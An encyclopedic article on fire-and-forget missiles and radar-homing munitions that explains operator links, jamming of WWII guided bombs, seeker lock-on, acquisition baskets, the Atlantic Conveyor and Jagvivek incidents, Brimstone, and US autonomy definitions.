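# Fire-and-forget missiles and radar-hunting loitering munitions: weapons that finish an attack without an operator link

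## The operator link and how it is denied

A fire-and-forget missile is a guided weapon that needs no guidance from its launcher or operator after firing. It carries a seeker, the sensor and processor that detect a target and steer the missile towards it. Armed forces have used such weapons since the Second World War. They include heat-seeking missiles, anti-ship missiles with their own radar, and anti-radiation weapons, which home on radar transmissions. They also include some loitering munitions, expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before attacking, such as the well-known Israeli Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars.

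Fire-and-forget missiles and radar-hunting loitering munitions can finish an attack without an operator link, the radio, wire or satellite connection a person uses to guide, approve or stop a weapon in flight. Some are built without a link, while others have one but can continue the attack after losing it. Link denial is the loss of that connection through jamming, terrain, distance or the destruction of equipment.

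### The steps of an attack

A weapon can perform some of the tasks in an attack while people perform the rest. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) list ten such tasks, from acquiring a target to detonating the warhead, and argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. Five steps are enough to discuss control: finding (noticing that an object is there), identifying (determining what it is), choosing (deciding to attack this object and no other), steering (bringing the weapon to it), and striking (setting off the warhead).

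Under command guidance, a person steers the weapon remotely for the whole flight. A seeker can take over only the steering, or the earlier steps as well.

| Step | Command guidance | Seeker, target chosen before firing | Seeker that searches after firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Crew | Crew | Seeker, inside an area that people set |
| Identifying | Crew | Crew | Seeker, using a stored target profile |
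| Choosing | Crew | Crew | Seeker, among objects that fit the profile |
| Steering | Operator, through the link | Seeker | Seeker |
| Striking | Fuze in the weapon | Fuze in the weapon | Fuze in the weapon |

A command-guided weapon needs a link only for steering, but the link also lets the operator abort the attack. An operator who realises halfway through the flight that the ship below is friendly can steer the bomb into the sea. If a seeker does the steering, the operator can't do this unless the designers add a separate link for calling the weapon off. If the weapon also searches for its target after firing, people choose only the target profile, which is the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, and the approximate search area, while the weapon selects the individual object.

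### How a link fails

A radio-guided weapon has to pick its operator's signal out of everything else that reaches its antenna. A jammer transmits on the same frequency, strongly enough that the receiver cannot make out the commands. Received radio power falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. If the operator transmits with power Po from a distance do, and the jammer with power Pj from a distance dj, then, leaving antennas aside, the ratio of jamming to command signal at the weapon is (Pj / Po) × (do / dj)². This ratio rises as a bomb flies away from its bomber and towards a jamming ship. If the transmitters are equally powerful, a bomb one mile from the ship and three miles from its bomber receives nine times as much jamming power as command power.

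Terrain and distance can break a link even without enemy interference. Radio signals at the frequencies suited to guidance travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and the curve of the Earth block them. The usual approximation for radio range in kilometres over a smooth sea is 4.1 × (√h1 + √h2), where h1 and h2 are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A ship with an antenna at 25 metres loses its link to a missile flying at 9 metres after about 33 kilometres. A relay aircraft or satellite extends the range but gives the enemy another target to jam or destroy. A guidance wire is immune to radio jamming, but it can snap, and its length limits how far the weapon can fly.

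### The Hs 293 and the Fritz X

The classic case of link denial involves two German radio-controlled bombs of 1943 and 1944. The Henschel Hs 293 was a rocket-boosted glide bomb for use against small or unarmoured ships. The Fritz X weighed over 3,000 pounds and could pierce a battleship's deck. Both used the same control system, which a crewman in the bomber operated with a joystick. According to Cox (2018) in *Fritz X*, an official US Navy history, the operator had to keep both bomb and target in sight for the entire flight while the bomber held a straight and level course. Flares or lights in the bomb's fins helped the operator follow it.

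The Luftwaffe first tried the weapons against Sicilian ports in July 1943, with little success. On 27 August an Hs 293 sank the British sloop *Egret*. On 9 September two Fritz X hits destroyed the battleship *Roma* as the Italian fleet sailed to join the Allies, killing 1,393 men. C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine for combat information officers, reported that nearly half of the bombs launched off Salerno that month were hits or damaging near misses.

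The Allies began by jamming the wrong frequencies. Prisoners' reports had suggested a band around 20 megahertz, and the hurried jamming there greatly improved morale but had no effect on the bombs. The US Navy then sent two destroyer escorts, *Frederick C. Davis* and *Herbert C. Jones*, to the Mediterranean with receivers that covered almost the whole usable spectrum. On 6 November 1943, during an attack on a convoy off Algeria, their operators logged transmissions between 48 and 50 megahertz when lookouts saw missiles leave the bombers. By 26 November the crews had rebuilt their jammers for that band, and men on deck watched several bombs go out of control. *Herbert C. Jones* delayed jamming long enough to record one control signal. The Naval Research Laboratory used the recording to design equipment for much stronger jammers.

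The Germans could choose from twenty channels, and each signal carried two pairs of tones, one for left and right and the other for up and down. Even after the band had been found, a jammer had to transmit almost exactly on the right channel and imitate one of the tones. Each bomb flew for less than a minute, so the Navy trained its operators to find and jam a signal within fifteen seconds. German engineers had also shaped the bomb's antenna to favour signals from the bomber above over signals from the sea, which offset some of the advantage that a jamming ship gains as the bomb approaches. Military Wiki's *Henschel Hs 293*, an amateur-written source, describes an Allied jammer that did not need to find the channel because it attacked the 3-megahertz frequency to which the receiver converted every command, whichever channel the crew had selected.

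At Anzio, from late January 1944, the two escorts faced more than 75 air attacks in 48 days and jammed over a hundred guidance signals. Several ships were still hit, including the British destroyer *Jervis*. Later that spring the Navy assigned jamming ships to all important Mediterranean convoys, and C.I.C. records no radio-guided bomb hitting a ship in a convoy with a jamming ship. During the landings in southern France in August, one of about twenty bombs hit. The Luftwaffe did not use the weapons after 19 August 1944.

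The men who saw bombs veer off are good evidence that jamming worked, but it was probably not the only reason for the fall from nearly one in two to one in twenty. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Salerno estimate counts damaging near misses and comes from a month when the defenders were still unprepared. Smoke screens also hid ships from the operators, and Allied fighters shot down bombers that could not turn away. *German Guided Bombs Part 4*, on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, reports that the Luftwaffe disbanded some units for lack of aircraft. C.I.C., a magazine of the service that ran the jamming, attributed the end of the campaign to a probable combination of causes, including jamming, even though the service had every reason to claim the credit.

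German engineers had several possible replies. The simplest was to change frequency. The twenty channels allowed this within the band of 48 to 50 megahertz, but Allied operators who watched for a move outside it never found one. Henschel also developed a wire-guided version of its bomb, the Hs 293B, which the Luftwaffe never used in combat. Homing would have been the most thorough reply, since a bomb that steers by its own sensor has no command signal to jam, but neither bomb reached service with a seeker. An opponent can still try to deceive a homing bomb's sensor. Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles avoided jamming by flying without radio control to a preset point, but they could hit little smaller than a city.

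### Why designers wanted seekers

Homing weapons were in use before this jamming began. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, dates the combat debut of the American Fido torpedo, which homed on the sound of submarines, to May 1943. That was two months before the first German guided-bomb attack and six months before anyone successfully jammed a guided bomb. Jamming was one of several motives for developing seekers, and rarely the main one.

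The safety of the launch crew was another reason to remove the operator link. A Fritz X crew had to fly a steady course within sight of the target's guns and escorting fighters until the bomb landed. A crew with a fire-and-forget weapon can turn for home as soon as it has fired.

Range also mattered, because an operator cannot steer a missile by eye to a ship over the horizon, and small aiming errors grow with distance. An error of one thousandth of a radian causes a miss of one metre at one kilometre and twenty metres at twenty kilometres. A seeker's view improves as it approaches the target, and it can adjust if the target has moved since firing. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew out along a bearing and, if it found nothing there, used its own radar to search the area the ship could have reached in the meantime.

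The number of munitions can also make operator links impractical. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, each able to pick out and attack a vehicle by itself. Steering them all by command would take 40 operators and 40 links during a very short fall. Speed also favoured automatic engagement, most of all in defence. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can engage automatically under human supervision, because some attacks arrive too fast for a person to respond.

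Even where a data link was feasible, it had drawbacks. US officials worried that an experimental search weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, might hit the wrong targets. A link would have let a person check the targets, but Work notes that it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack. The Department of Defense never fielded the weapon.

Denying the link may matter more today for small drones, whose pilots depend on a radio connection. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, pilots selected the targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal. It also describes the Russian V2U, a loitering munition that can operate where jamming blocks radio control. Ukrainian intelligence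 called the V2U autonomous, and it reportedly uses AI to select its own targets. These reports come from a war in progress, and independent confirmation is scarce.

### The US definitions and the loop

The most widely quoted official definitions come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current version defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated," it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

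The directive's 2012 text used "human operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person. The definition of an autonomous weapon also covers "operator-supervised" systems, which can select and engage targets by themselves but that a person can override. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to review and update the directive within 90 days. No revised text had appeared by late September, so the 2023 wording still stands.

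Both definitions depend on who selects the target. A weapon that steers itself and cannot be recalled before it strikes can still count as semi-autonomous if a person selected what it attacks. How specific that selection must be is less clear, because a "specific target group" may be a particular tank formation or flotilla. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive's wording does not settle whether a drone that searches for single tanks nearby is still attacking the group the commander selected.

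Public debate more often uses the term "loop". As Scharre and Horowitz define it, a person is "in the loop" when the machine performs a task and then waits for human input before continuing, "on the loop" when the machine runs by itself but the person is watching and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

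The loop terms match the US definitions only loosely, and the match fails for the weapons described here. The loop terms concern who can act while the machine is working, whereas the US definitions concern who selected the target. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop until firing and out of it a second later, but the missile is semi-autonomous throughout. Keeping a person in or on the loop after launch requires a working operator link, which jamming or distance can remove. US policy does not require a person to stay in or on the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use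 of force", and for a fire-and-forget missile they must exercise that judgment before launch.

Why, then, did states accept weapons that nobody can call back once fired? And do their reasons still hold for learned target recognition, where a weapon identifies its target using a model trained on examples instead of comparing sensor measurements with stored values?

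## Missiles that home without an operator

Two American weapons of the Second World War, Fido and Bat, divided the work between crew and seeker in different ways. Fido was a torpedo that aircraft dropped near German submarines. It carried hydrophones (underwater microphones) around the middle of its body. The body muffled sound from the far side, so the hydrophones nearest a submarine picked up its noise most strongly, and the torpedo could home by turning towards the louder side. The aircrew chose the submarine and where to drop the torpedo, but the seeker had to find the submarine after the torpedo entered the water.

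Bat was an anti-ship glide bomb that, unlike the Fritz X and the Hs 293, had a seeker. It transmitted radar pulses and steered towards the echo. Before release, the bomber's crew aimed the bomb's radar at a ship and waited until the radar was tracking it. According to Work, in 1945 Bat became the first glide bomb to use its own radar to home on ships in combat.

Bat used lock-on before launch, in which the seeker is already tracking the chosen target when the crew fires, while Fido used lock-on after launch, in which the seeker must find the target in flight. Most later homing missiles use one method or the other, and some offer both. The choice matters for control because it determines how sure a person can be, when firing, about what the weapon will hit.

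### Lock-on before launch

The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that one soldier can fire from the shoulder, entered service in 1996. The gunner looks for vehicles through a sight with a thermal camera, which shows warm objects such as engines against a cooler background. After finding a vehicle, the gunner switches to the picture from the missile's seeker, which is also a thermal camera, and adjusts brackets on the screen until they frame the target. On the gunner's command, the seeker stores the image inside the brackets and starts to track it. The gunner checks that the brackets stay on the vehicle, fires, and can then take cover or reload.

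In flight, a processor in the missile compares the stored image with many positions in each new picture, treats the closest match as the target's position, and steers the missile accordingly. The target looks larger as the missile approaches. A tank three metres wide takes up an angle of 1.5 thousandths of a radian at two kilometres and ten times that at 200 metres. An image from the moment of launch would soon stop matching, so the processor keeps replacing the stored image with a more recent one.

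Before launch, the gunner chooses the target, identifies it, and decides whether attacking it is lawful and worthwhile. The missile then tracks that target without reassessing any of these decisions. Its seeker stores an image of one object and has no general description of a tank, so if the gunner mistakes a friendly tank or a civilian lorry for an enemy vehicle, the missile will home on it just as accurately. Human mistakes of this kind are common. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators had made most of the misidentifications.

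The track can also fail. A decoy may give the seeker a stronger signal than the target does. Early versions of the AIM-9 Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile that first saw combat in 1958, steered towards a hot spot instead of matching an image, so a pilot under attack could draw one away with a burning flare. Smoke, dust or a building may also hide the target. A processor can briefly predict where a moving vehicle should reappear, but the prediction gets worse the longer the vehicle stays hidden.

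The missile may also switch to tracking another object. When two similar vehicles pass close together, the best match can shift from one to the other. The missile then updates its stored image with a picture of the wrong vehicle, which makes the error permanent.

Most failed tracks end in a miss. If the track transfers to another object, the missile can attack that object by mistake. Few objects are at risk when the seeker locks on before launch, because it has a narrow view, the flight lasts seconds, and the gunner saw the surroundings just before firing. A car could still pull up beside the target tank in those seconds, and the gunner would have no way to stop the missile.

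The method works only if the seeker can detect the target from the launch point. In a paper for a NATO research meeting, Britton, Manchanda and Salmond (2005) discussed Maverick, an air-to-ground missile that an operator locks on to the target before release. They judged such weapons entirely suitable if the aircraft can safely get close enough, but air defences may prevent that. They suggested putting a seeker in a stand-off weapon, which an aircraft releases from a safe distance. The seeker would be the last element in a chain of information that starts at long range.

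### Lock-on after launch and the acquisition basket

Fighter pilots often fire at aircraft too far away to see. In Scharre and Horowitz's account of such an engagement, a computer identifies possible targets, usually from radar, and the pilot gets data instead of a picture. The pilot considers the other aircraft's altitude, speed and response to electronic identification signals, along with the wider situation, and decides whether to attack. A missile that locks on after launch carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot has chosen. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters.

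The American AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM) can work this way. Its radar is much smaller than the fighter's and has a shorter range, so on a long shot the missile first flies towards the point where the fighter's computer predicts the target will be. It steers using inertial sensors, which measure its own acceleration and turning, and the fighter can send corrections by radio as the target manoeuvres. Near the predicted point, the missile's own radar takes over, and the missile needs nothing more from the fighter. If the pilot turns away before then, the corrections stop, but the missile still flies to the last predicted point, which is based on older information, and searches there.

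The acquisition basket is the area a seeker can search when it switches on, so it determines what the missile might attack. If the basket contains only the aircraft the pilot chose, the pilot has in effect chosen the target, even though the missile finds it without help. If a friendly fighter or an airliner is also in the basket and fits the parameters, the missile may attack that instead. Scharre and Horowitz say that pilots rely on tactics and procedures to ensure that only intended targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Designers help by limiting the seeker's field of view and search time. How much control a missile's users have therefore can't be judged from its specifications, because the same AMRAAM is far more predictable over an empty battle zone than near an air route.

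In *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, Lipton (2023) reports Scharre's comparison of such missiles to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". The comparison fits in that a person chooses the target and the missile chases it, but it is too generous because the missile, unlike a dog, can't be called back.

Lipton classifies Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile, as having limited autonomy, like AMRAAM. Ships, submarines and aircraft can fire it at a ship over the horizon. It flies low towards the expected position and then switches on its radar. The size of the basket, the area the seeker searches, depends on what the launch crew knows. If they know the ship's direction and distance, they can have the seeker switch on late and search a small patch of sea. If they know only the direction, the seeker has to switch on early and search a long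 strip, and the missile may come across another ship before it reaches the right one.

### How range enlarges the basket

In a hypothetical example, a crew fires a missile at a warship 100 kilometres away, and nobody updates the missile in flight. At 240 metres per second, the missile takes 417 seconds to get there. A ship moving at 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, can travel 6.25 kilometres in that time, and the crew doesn't know in which direction. When the missile arrives, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 123 square kilometres.

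Suppose neutral ships are scattered at random over the sea, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres. The circle then contains an average of 1.23 neutral ships, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−1.23), or about 29%. For a shot from 20 kilometres, the target can move only 1.25 kilometres, so the circle covers about 5 square kilometres and the chance rises to about 95%. In general, for a target moving at speed v and a missile fired from range R at speed V, the circle's area is π(vR/V)². With d neutral ships per square kilometre, the chance that none is inside is e^(−d × area).

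| Range | Flight time | Farthest the ship can move | Area to search | Chance of no neutral ship inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 83 s | 1.25 km | 5 km² | 95% |
| 50 km | 208 s | 3.1 km | 31 km² | 74% |
| 100 km | 417 s | 6.25 km | 123 km² | 29% |
| 200 km | 833 s | 12.5 km | 491 km² | under 1% |

The area grows with the square of the range, so five times the range means twenty-five times the area. Doubling the missile's speed cuts the area to a quarter. An update in flight helps even more. If an aircraft watching the warship sends its position when the missile has 20 kilometres left to fly, the chance is 95% again, whatever the original range. That update requires a working operator link, which fire-and-forget missiles are meant to work without.

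These percentages depend on strong assumptions. Real ships gather in shipping lanes and near ports, so the danger is greater than the table shows in a busy strait and smaller in an empty ocean. The example also assumes that the crew knew the ship's exact position at launch. With an error of up to two kilometres, the circle for the 100-kilometre shot would grow to 214 square kilometres and the chance would be about 12%. Finally, the example assumes that the seeker searches the whole circle. A seeker that searches less of it will come across fewer neutral ships but is also more likely to miss the warship. Even if a neutral ship is in the circle, a mistaken attack isn't certain, because the seeker may find the warship first or tell the two apart.

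The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) began a search if it found no ship at the end of its path. This reduced the risk of missing but made the basket large, and the target ship keeps moving during the search. In the example above, another five minutes of searching after a 100-kilometre flight would enlarge the circle to about 363 square kilometres and reduce the chance that the circle held no neutral ship to under 3%.

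Work groups TASM with autonomous weapons because it searched an assigned area for a class of targets, though the crew still had a particular ship in mind when they fired. In his account, TASM differs from Harpoon in how far the seeker may search for a target, which is a difference of degree. The US Navy never used TASM in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s.

### The Exocets that hit Atlantic Conveyor

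On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two French-built Exocet missiles at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers *Hermes* and *Invincible*. The missiles hit *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores for the landing force, and twelve men died. According to *The Exocet Threat*, a self-published account, the launching aircraft gave an Exocet the target's coordinates, and the missile flew towards them just above the waves. It switched on its own radar only near the end of its flight, so it locked on after launch.

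In a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1983), the British government said the ships had fired chaff, clouds of metallised strips that reflect radar and act as false targets. It said the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area.

In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), a former officer of the ship, reconstructs the attack from logs, declassified papers, witnesses and the report of the official Board of Inquiry. In this account, the pilots climbed twice to use their radar. The second time, they detected two large ships behind a smaller one, chose the largest, and fired from within about 30 miles. The smaller ship was the frigate *Ambuscade*, which fired chaff as the missiles approached.

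Brooks estimates that the seekers switched on about five miles from where *Hermes* should have been. He thinks they probably locked on to chaff briefly, flew through the cloud, lost the false target and searched again. *Hermes* had turned her bow towards the missiles to reduce her radar echo, while *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning and showing some of her side. One or both missiles then steered for her.

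No recording of what the seekers detected is known, so this sequence is inferred from witness accounts and from how the missile normally worked. Several accounts are consistent with it. The crew of *Ambuscade* saw the missiles turn left, and a lookout on *Hermes*, facing them, saw one turn to his right and hit the container ship. Operators on *Hermes* had reported a change in signal, which they interpreted as a lock on their own ship.

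The sources disagree about the intended target. Brooks argues that it was *Hermes*, and according to the archive catalogue, a Ministry of Defence situation report from that evening, *MOD sitrep from HMS Hermes*, records two Exocets fired at the carrier. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group, thought the pilots had probably fired at *Ambuscade*. Alternatively, the pilots may have picked *Atlantic Conveyor*'s echo and mistaken her for a carrier, in which case the seekers worked as intended. The parliamentary answer counts against that because it places her at the edge of the search area, and a ship the pilots had aimed at should have been near the middle.

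Brooks also blames an order from the flagship, *Hermes*. *Atlantic Conveyor* was supposed to turn her stern to the missiles by steering 130 degrees, but the order was to steer 040. He suspects that someone garbled an instruction to turn 40 degrees to port. The order's effect on the missiles is less certain than he implies. According to the Board of Inquiry, as quoted by the British military blog Think Defence, both missiles hit the port quarter while the ship was still turning through about 90 degrees. Brooks reports that they came from 30 degrees off her stern. Only part of her side therefore faced them at impact, though her angle may have been different when the seekers locked on to her.

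The attack was mistaken in that the pilots had meant to hit a warship, but *Atlantic Conveyor* was not a bystander. She was carrying cluster bombs and military helicopters, and the commander of the British land forces considered her destruction the most serious loss of the war. The warships' chaff had worked as intended, but it left the missiles searching near a merchant ship that had no chaff of her own. Woodward concluded in his war diary that using merchant ships as spare targets was probably a poor idea unless they had chaff too.

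### The Harpoon that hit Jagvivek

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon with no explosive warhead at an old ship serving as a practice target near Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* and killed one of her crew. Deseret News, in *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988), quoted the Navy's statement that the missile had passed close enough to the merchant ship's path "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target". The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman* also reported the Navy's explanation that the guidance system had locked on to *Jagvivek*.

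A second report, the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of the ship's presence. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean and issued notice four days earlier. A spokesman said it was standard practice to survey such an area for ships before firing, and that he would find it hard to believe nobody had done so that day. The captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said the missile range had given him a course to steer and told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the danger area. These accounts date from the first two days, when the Navy's inquiry was just beginning, so the question of fault remains open. The Navy's account of the seeker is fairly credible, because the Navy had no obvious motive to invent a flaw in how its own missile chose a target.

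The Navy gave Harpoon's speed as 684 miles per hour and its nominal range as 65 miles, so the flight lasted under six minutes. A freighter at 15 knots covers less than three kilometres in that time, so *Jagvivek* must have been close to the missile's path when the pilot fired from beyond visual range of both ships. The freighter was already at risk at launch, and a better check of the sea beforehand could have prevented the mistake. A link for aborting the attack would have saved the crewman only if someone had been watching the freighter.

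Scharre and Horowitz compare homing weapons with rocks and arrows, which nobody could recall either. Their example is the Wren, a German torpedo that ran straight for 400 metres before it began to listen for a ship's propellers. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, and its seeker only corrected their aim. The comparison fits how crews use homing weapons when all goes well. But unlike an arrow, which usually lands in open ground if it misses, a homing weapon that misses keeps responding to whatever its seeker can detect and may steer into another ship within reach. *Jagvivek* would probably have been safe from an unguided bomb dropped at the same practice target.

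### Brimstone

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that carries its own radar, though Britain later gave a person a role in guiding it. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* describes it as a fire-and-forget missile, designed during the Cold War to attack armoured formations and able to identify a target by itself on a busy battlefield. Its radar uses millimetre wavelengths, which are short enough to pick out some of a vehicle's detail. CSIS lists no other guidance for the original version.

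According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, the Royal Air Force obtained urgent funding in June 2008 to add laser guidance to the missile's seeker. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground shines a laser at the target, and the missile homes on the reflected spot. As long as the missile depends on the spot, that person can steer it by moving the laser, or spoil the attack by pointing the laser somewhere harmless. This gives the person much of the control that an operator link would, but cloud or smoke can block the laser, and the person has to keep the target in view.

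Writers on autonomous weapons often attribute the change to the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, the orders that set when forces may attack. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. FlightGlobal wrote in 2011 that the original radar seeker was incompatible with the rules for the conflicts of the time, and that the new one added the required ability to positively identify targets. Defense Media Network, a military trade publication, said the rules required someone to watch the engagement until impact. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), advertises an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

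British officials were vaguer. In the 2008 report, the Ministry of Defence said only that the work would make existing weapons more suitable for their environment, and the head of the air force spoke of more capability against current targets. Neither mentioned the rules. FlightGlobal's explanation was that a person in the loop would reduce the risk of targeting errors and harm to bystanders, which could have been reason enough regardless of the rules. Iraq also came first in the deployment schedule, since the Tornado aircraft that carried the missile weren't due in Afghanistan until early 2009. That schedule casts doubt on FlightGlobal's later statement that the new missile was first used in combat in Afghanistan in 2008. The RAF Museum dates its first operational use to 2009.

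The sources support the narrower claim that Britain added laser guidance because a missile that found vehicles by radar alone was unsuited to wars among civilians. The rules of engagement were very probably part of the reason. Defense Media Network wrote that a school bus full of children looks much the same on radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. That probably exaggerates the resemblance, but a better radar would not remove the problem. A tank is military whoever is inside it, but a truck's shape doesn't show whether it is a lawful target or a family's transport.

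Britain also kept the original method. After the new version had entered service, Flight International reported that most British Brimstones still had the radar-only seeker. The upgraded missile kept a fire-and-forget mode too. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists it as the third of three modes, for attacking several targets at once. The first uses laser guidance for static targets with little or no radar echo, and the second combines laser and radar for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings.

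## Missiles that home on radar signals

Anti-radiation missiles attack radars, which, unlike most military targets, have to reveal themselves to work. A radar detects aircraft by sending out pulses and receiving the echoes, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up those pulses. They show the radar's direction and often its type, because radars built for different jobs transmit in different patterns.

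An attacking aircraft can also usually detect a radar before the radar detects it. The radar's pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads again on the way back, so the signal that returns to the radar weakens with the fourth power of the distance. If the aircraft doubles its distance from the radar, its receiver gets a quarter of the power it had before, while the radar gets a sixteenth.

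The radar crew's one simple defence is to switch the radar off. Designers of anti-radiation missiles have spent much of their effort since the 1960s on countering this tactic.

### From pulses to a target

The seeker in an anti-radiation missile is passive, so it receives signals but doesn't transmit any. It may pick up pulses from several radars at once. For each pulse, the processor measures features such as arrival time, frequency and direction. It then groups pulses with similar features and checks for a regular rhythm. For example, pulses that arrive at 0, 300, 1,000, 1,300, 2,000 and 2,300 microseconds could come from one radar with an uneven rhythm or from two radars that each transmit every 1,000 microseconds. If the pulses at 0, 1,000 and 2,000 microseconds have a frequency of 9.2 gigahertz and the others 9.6, two radars are more likely.

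The processor compares each group with an emitter library, a stored table of radar types and their signals. A made-up entry might list an air-defence radar with a frequency of 9.1 to 9.3 gigahertz and a pulse every 950 to 1,050 microseconds. Only one of the two radars above fits that entry. This method is called library matching, and an engineer can read the table to work out which signals the missile will accept. Wider limits help the missile recognise a real target whose crew has changed frequency, but they also make it accept more radars that nobody meant to attack.

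When a signal matches the type of radar the missile is looking for, the seeker estimates its direction by comparing what several antennas receive, and the missile turns towards the source. A single measurement gives a direction but no distance. The sideways miss is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the error, so an error of one degree causes a miss of about 175 metres at 10 kilometres. The missile can correct its course as it approaches if the radar keeps transmitting, and at one kilometre the same error causes a miss of about 17 metres. If the radar stops transmitting, the missile has only its last estimate. Vertical errors cause larger misses in a shallow dive, because a slight change of angle moves the point of impact a long way.

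| Distance when the radar stops | Time left | Miss to one side | Miss along the ground, 20-degree dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 60 s | 349 m | about 1,000 m |
| 10 km | 30 s | 175 m | about 500 m |
| 5 km | 15 s | 87 m | about 250 m |
| 1 km | 3 s | 17 m | about 50 m |

The times assume a speed of 1,200 kilometres per hour. The one-degree error is an illustration, not the published accuracy of any missile. Missiles that combine many measurements during flight can be more accurate.

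### Shrike, HARM, ALARM and AARGM

The American Shrike, which US forces first used over North Vietnam in the mid-1960s, had most of the weaknesses that later designs addressed. Each version of its seeker covered only part of the radio spectrum, so ground crews had to guess before take-off which radars the aircraft would meet. It had a shorter range than the Soviet-made SA-2 missiles whose radars it attacked. It also did not store the location a signal had come from, so it usually missed if it lost the signal. North Vietnamese crews learned to transmit briefly and switch off their radars when they suspected a launch.

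The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), in US service since the 1980s, gave radar crews less time to react. Its seeker covered a wide range of frequencies, so aircrews no longer had to guess before take-off which ones they would face. If the signal stopped, inertial sensors kept the missile flying towards the radar's estimated position. The accuracy of that estimate depended on the measurements the seeker had made before the signal stopped. A radar mounted on a vehicle could also be moved before the next attack.

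Switching off a radar also hurts the defenders, because it can't guide missiles while it is off. In Air & Space's *Above & Beyond*, a pilot recalls that Iraqi crews listened to American radio frequencies and often shut down when they heard "Magnum", the call for a HARM launch. Late in the 1991 Gulf War, pilots commonly made the call when a radar locked on to them. In 1982, Israel tricked crews into switching their radars on by flying decoys over suspected air-defence sites, then attacked the radars with anti-radiation missiles.

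Britain's ALARM missile, first used in 1991, could wait for a radar to come back on. If it found no signal, it could climb, open a parachute and hang in the air listening. When a suitable radar transmitted, the missile dropped the parachute and dived. This made it less useful for radar operators to switch off for a minute, but it also gave other radars in the area time to start transmitting after the aircrew had decided to fire.

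The AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM), which the US Navy brought into service in 2012, combines a passive seeker and satellite navigation with a small millimetre-wave radar, similar in principle to Brimstone's. If the enemy radar stops transmitting, the missile can fly to that radar's estimated position and use its own radar to search for an object that resembles a target. A longer-range version, the AARGM-ER, has a new rocket motor and body.

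Unlike Shrike's users, AARGM's users can limit where the missile may strike. The missile can match a distinctive signal while the target transmits, but once the target is silent, the missile has to rely on a position and a radar echo from its second sensor. A lorry parked near the air-defence vehicle may give a similar echo.

### What the crew knows when it fires

A crew can fire the same missile at a radar whose position it already knows, at one it has just detected, or towards an area where it expects some radar to transmit. The crew's decision about the target differs in each case.

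| Fired at | What the crew knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A known radar | Its type, position and usually its owner | Whether it has moved and whether it will transmit |
| A radar just detected | Its direction and probable type | Its exact position, its owner and what is nearby |
| Whatever transmits in an area | The signals that the missile will accept | Which radar it will attack, if any |

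When planners know a radar's position, they can study the site before take-off, looking for nearby houses and checking whether friendly forces have moved in. They can then load the position into the missile, and its seeker refines the aim they chose.

A pilot who has just detected a radar has much less information. A warning receiver in the cockpit, with a library of its own, shows the radar's probable type and direction. To estimate the distance, the aircraft can measure the direction again from another point. If it flies 10 kilometres across the line to a radar 50 kilometres away, the direction changes by about 11 degrees, and an error of one degree in that change shifts the estimated distance by more than four kilometres. A jet at airliner speed takes about 40 seconds to fly those 10 kilometres, and the pilot may not have that long if the radar is already guiding a missile.

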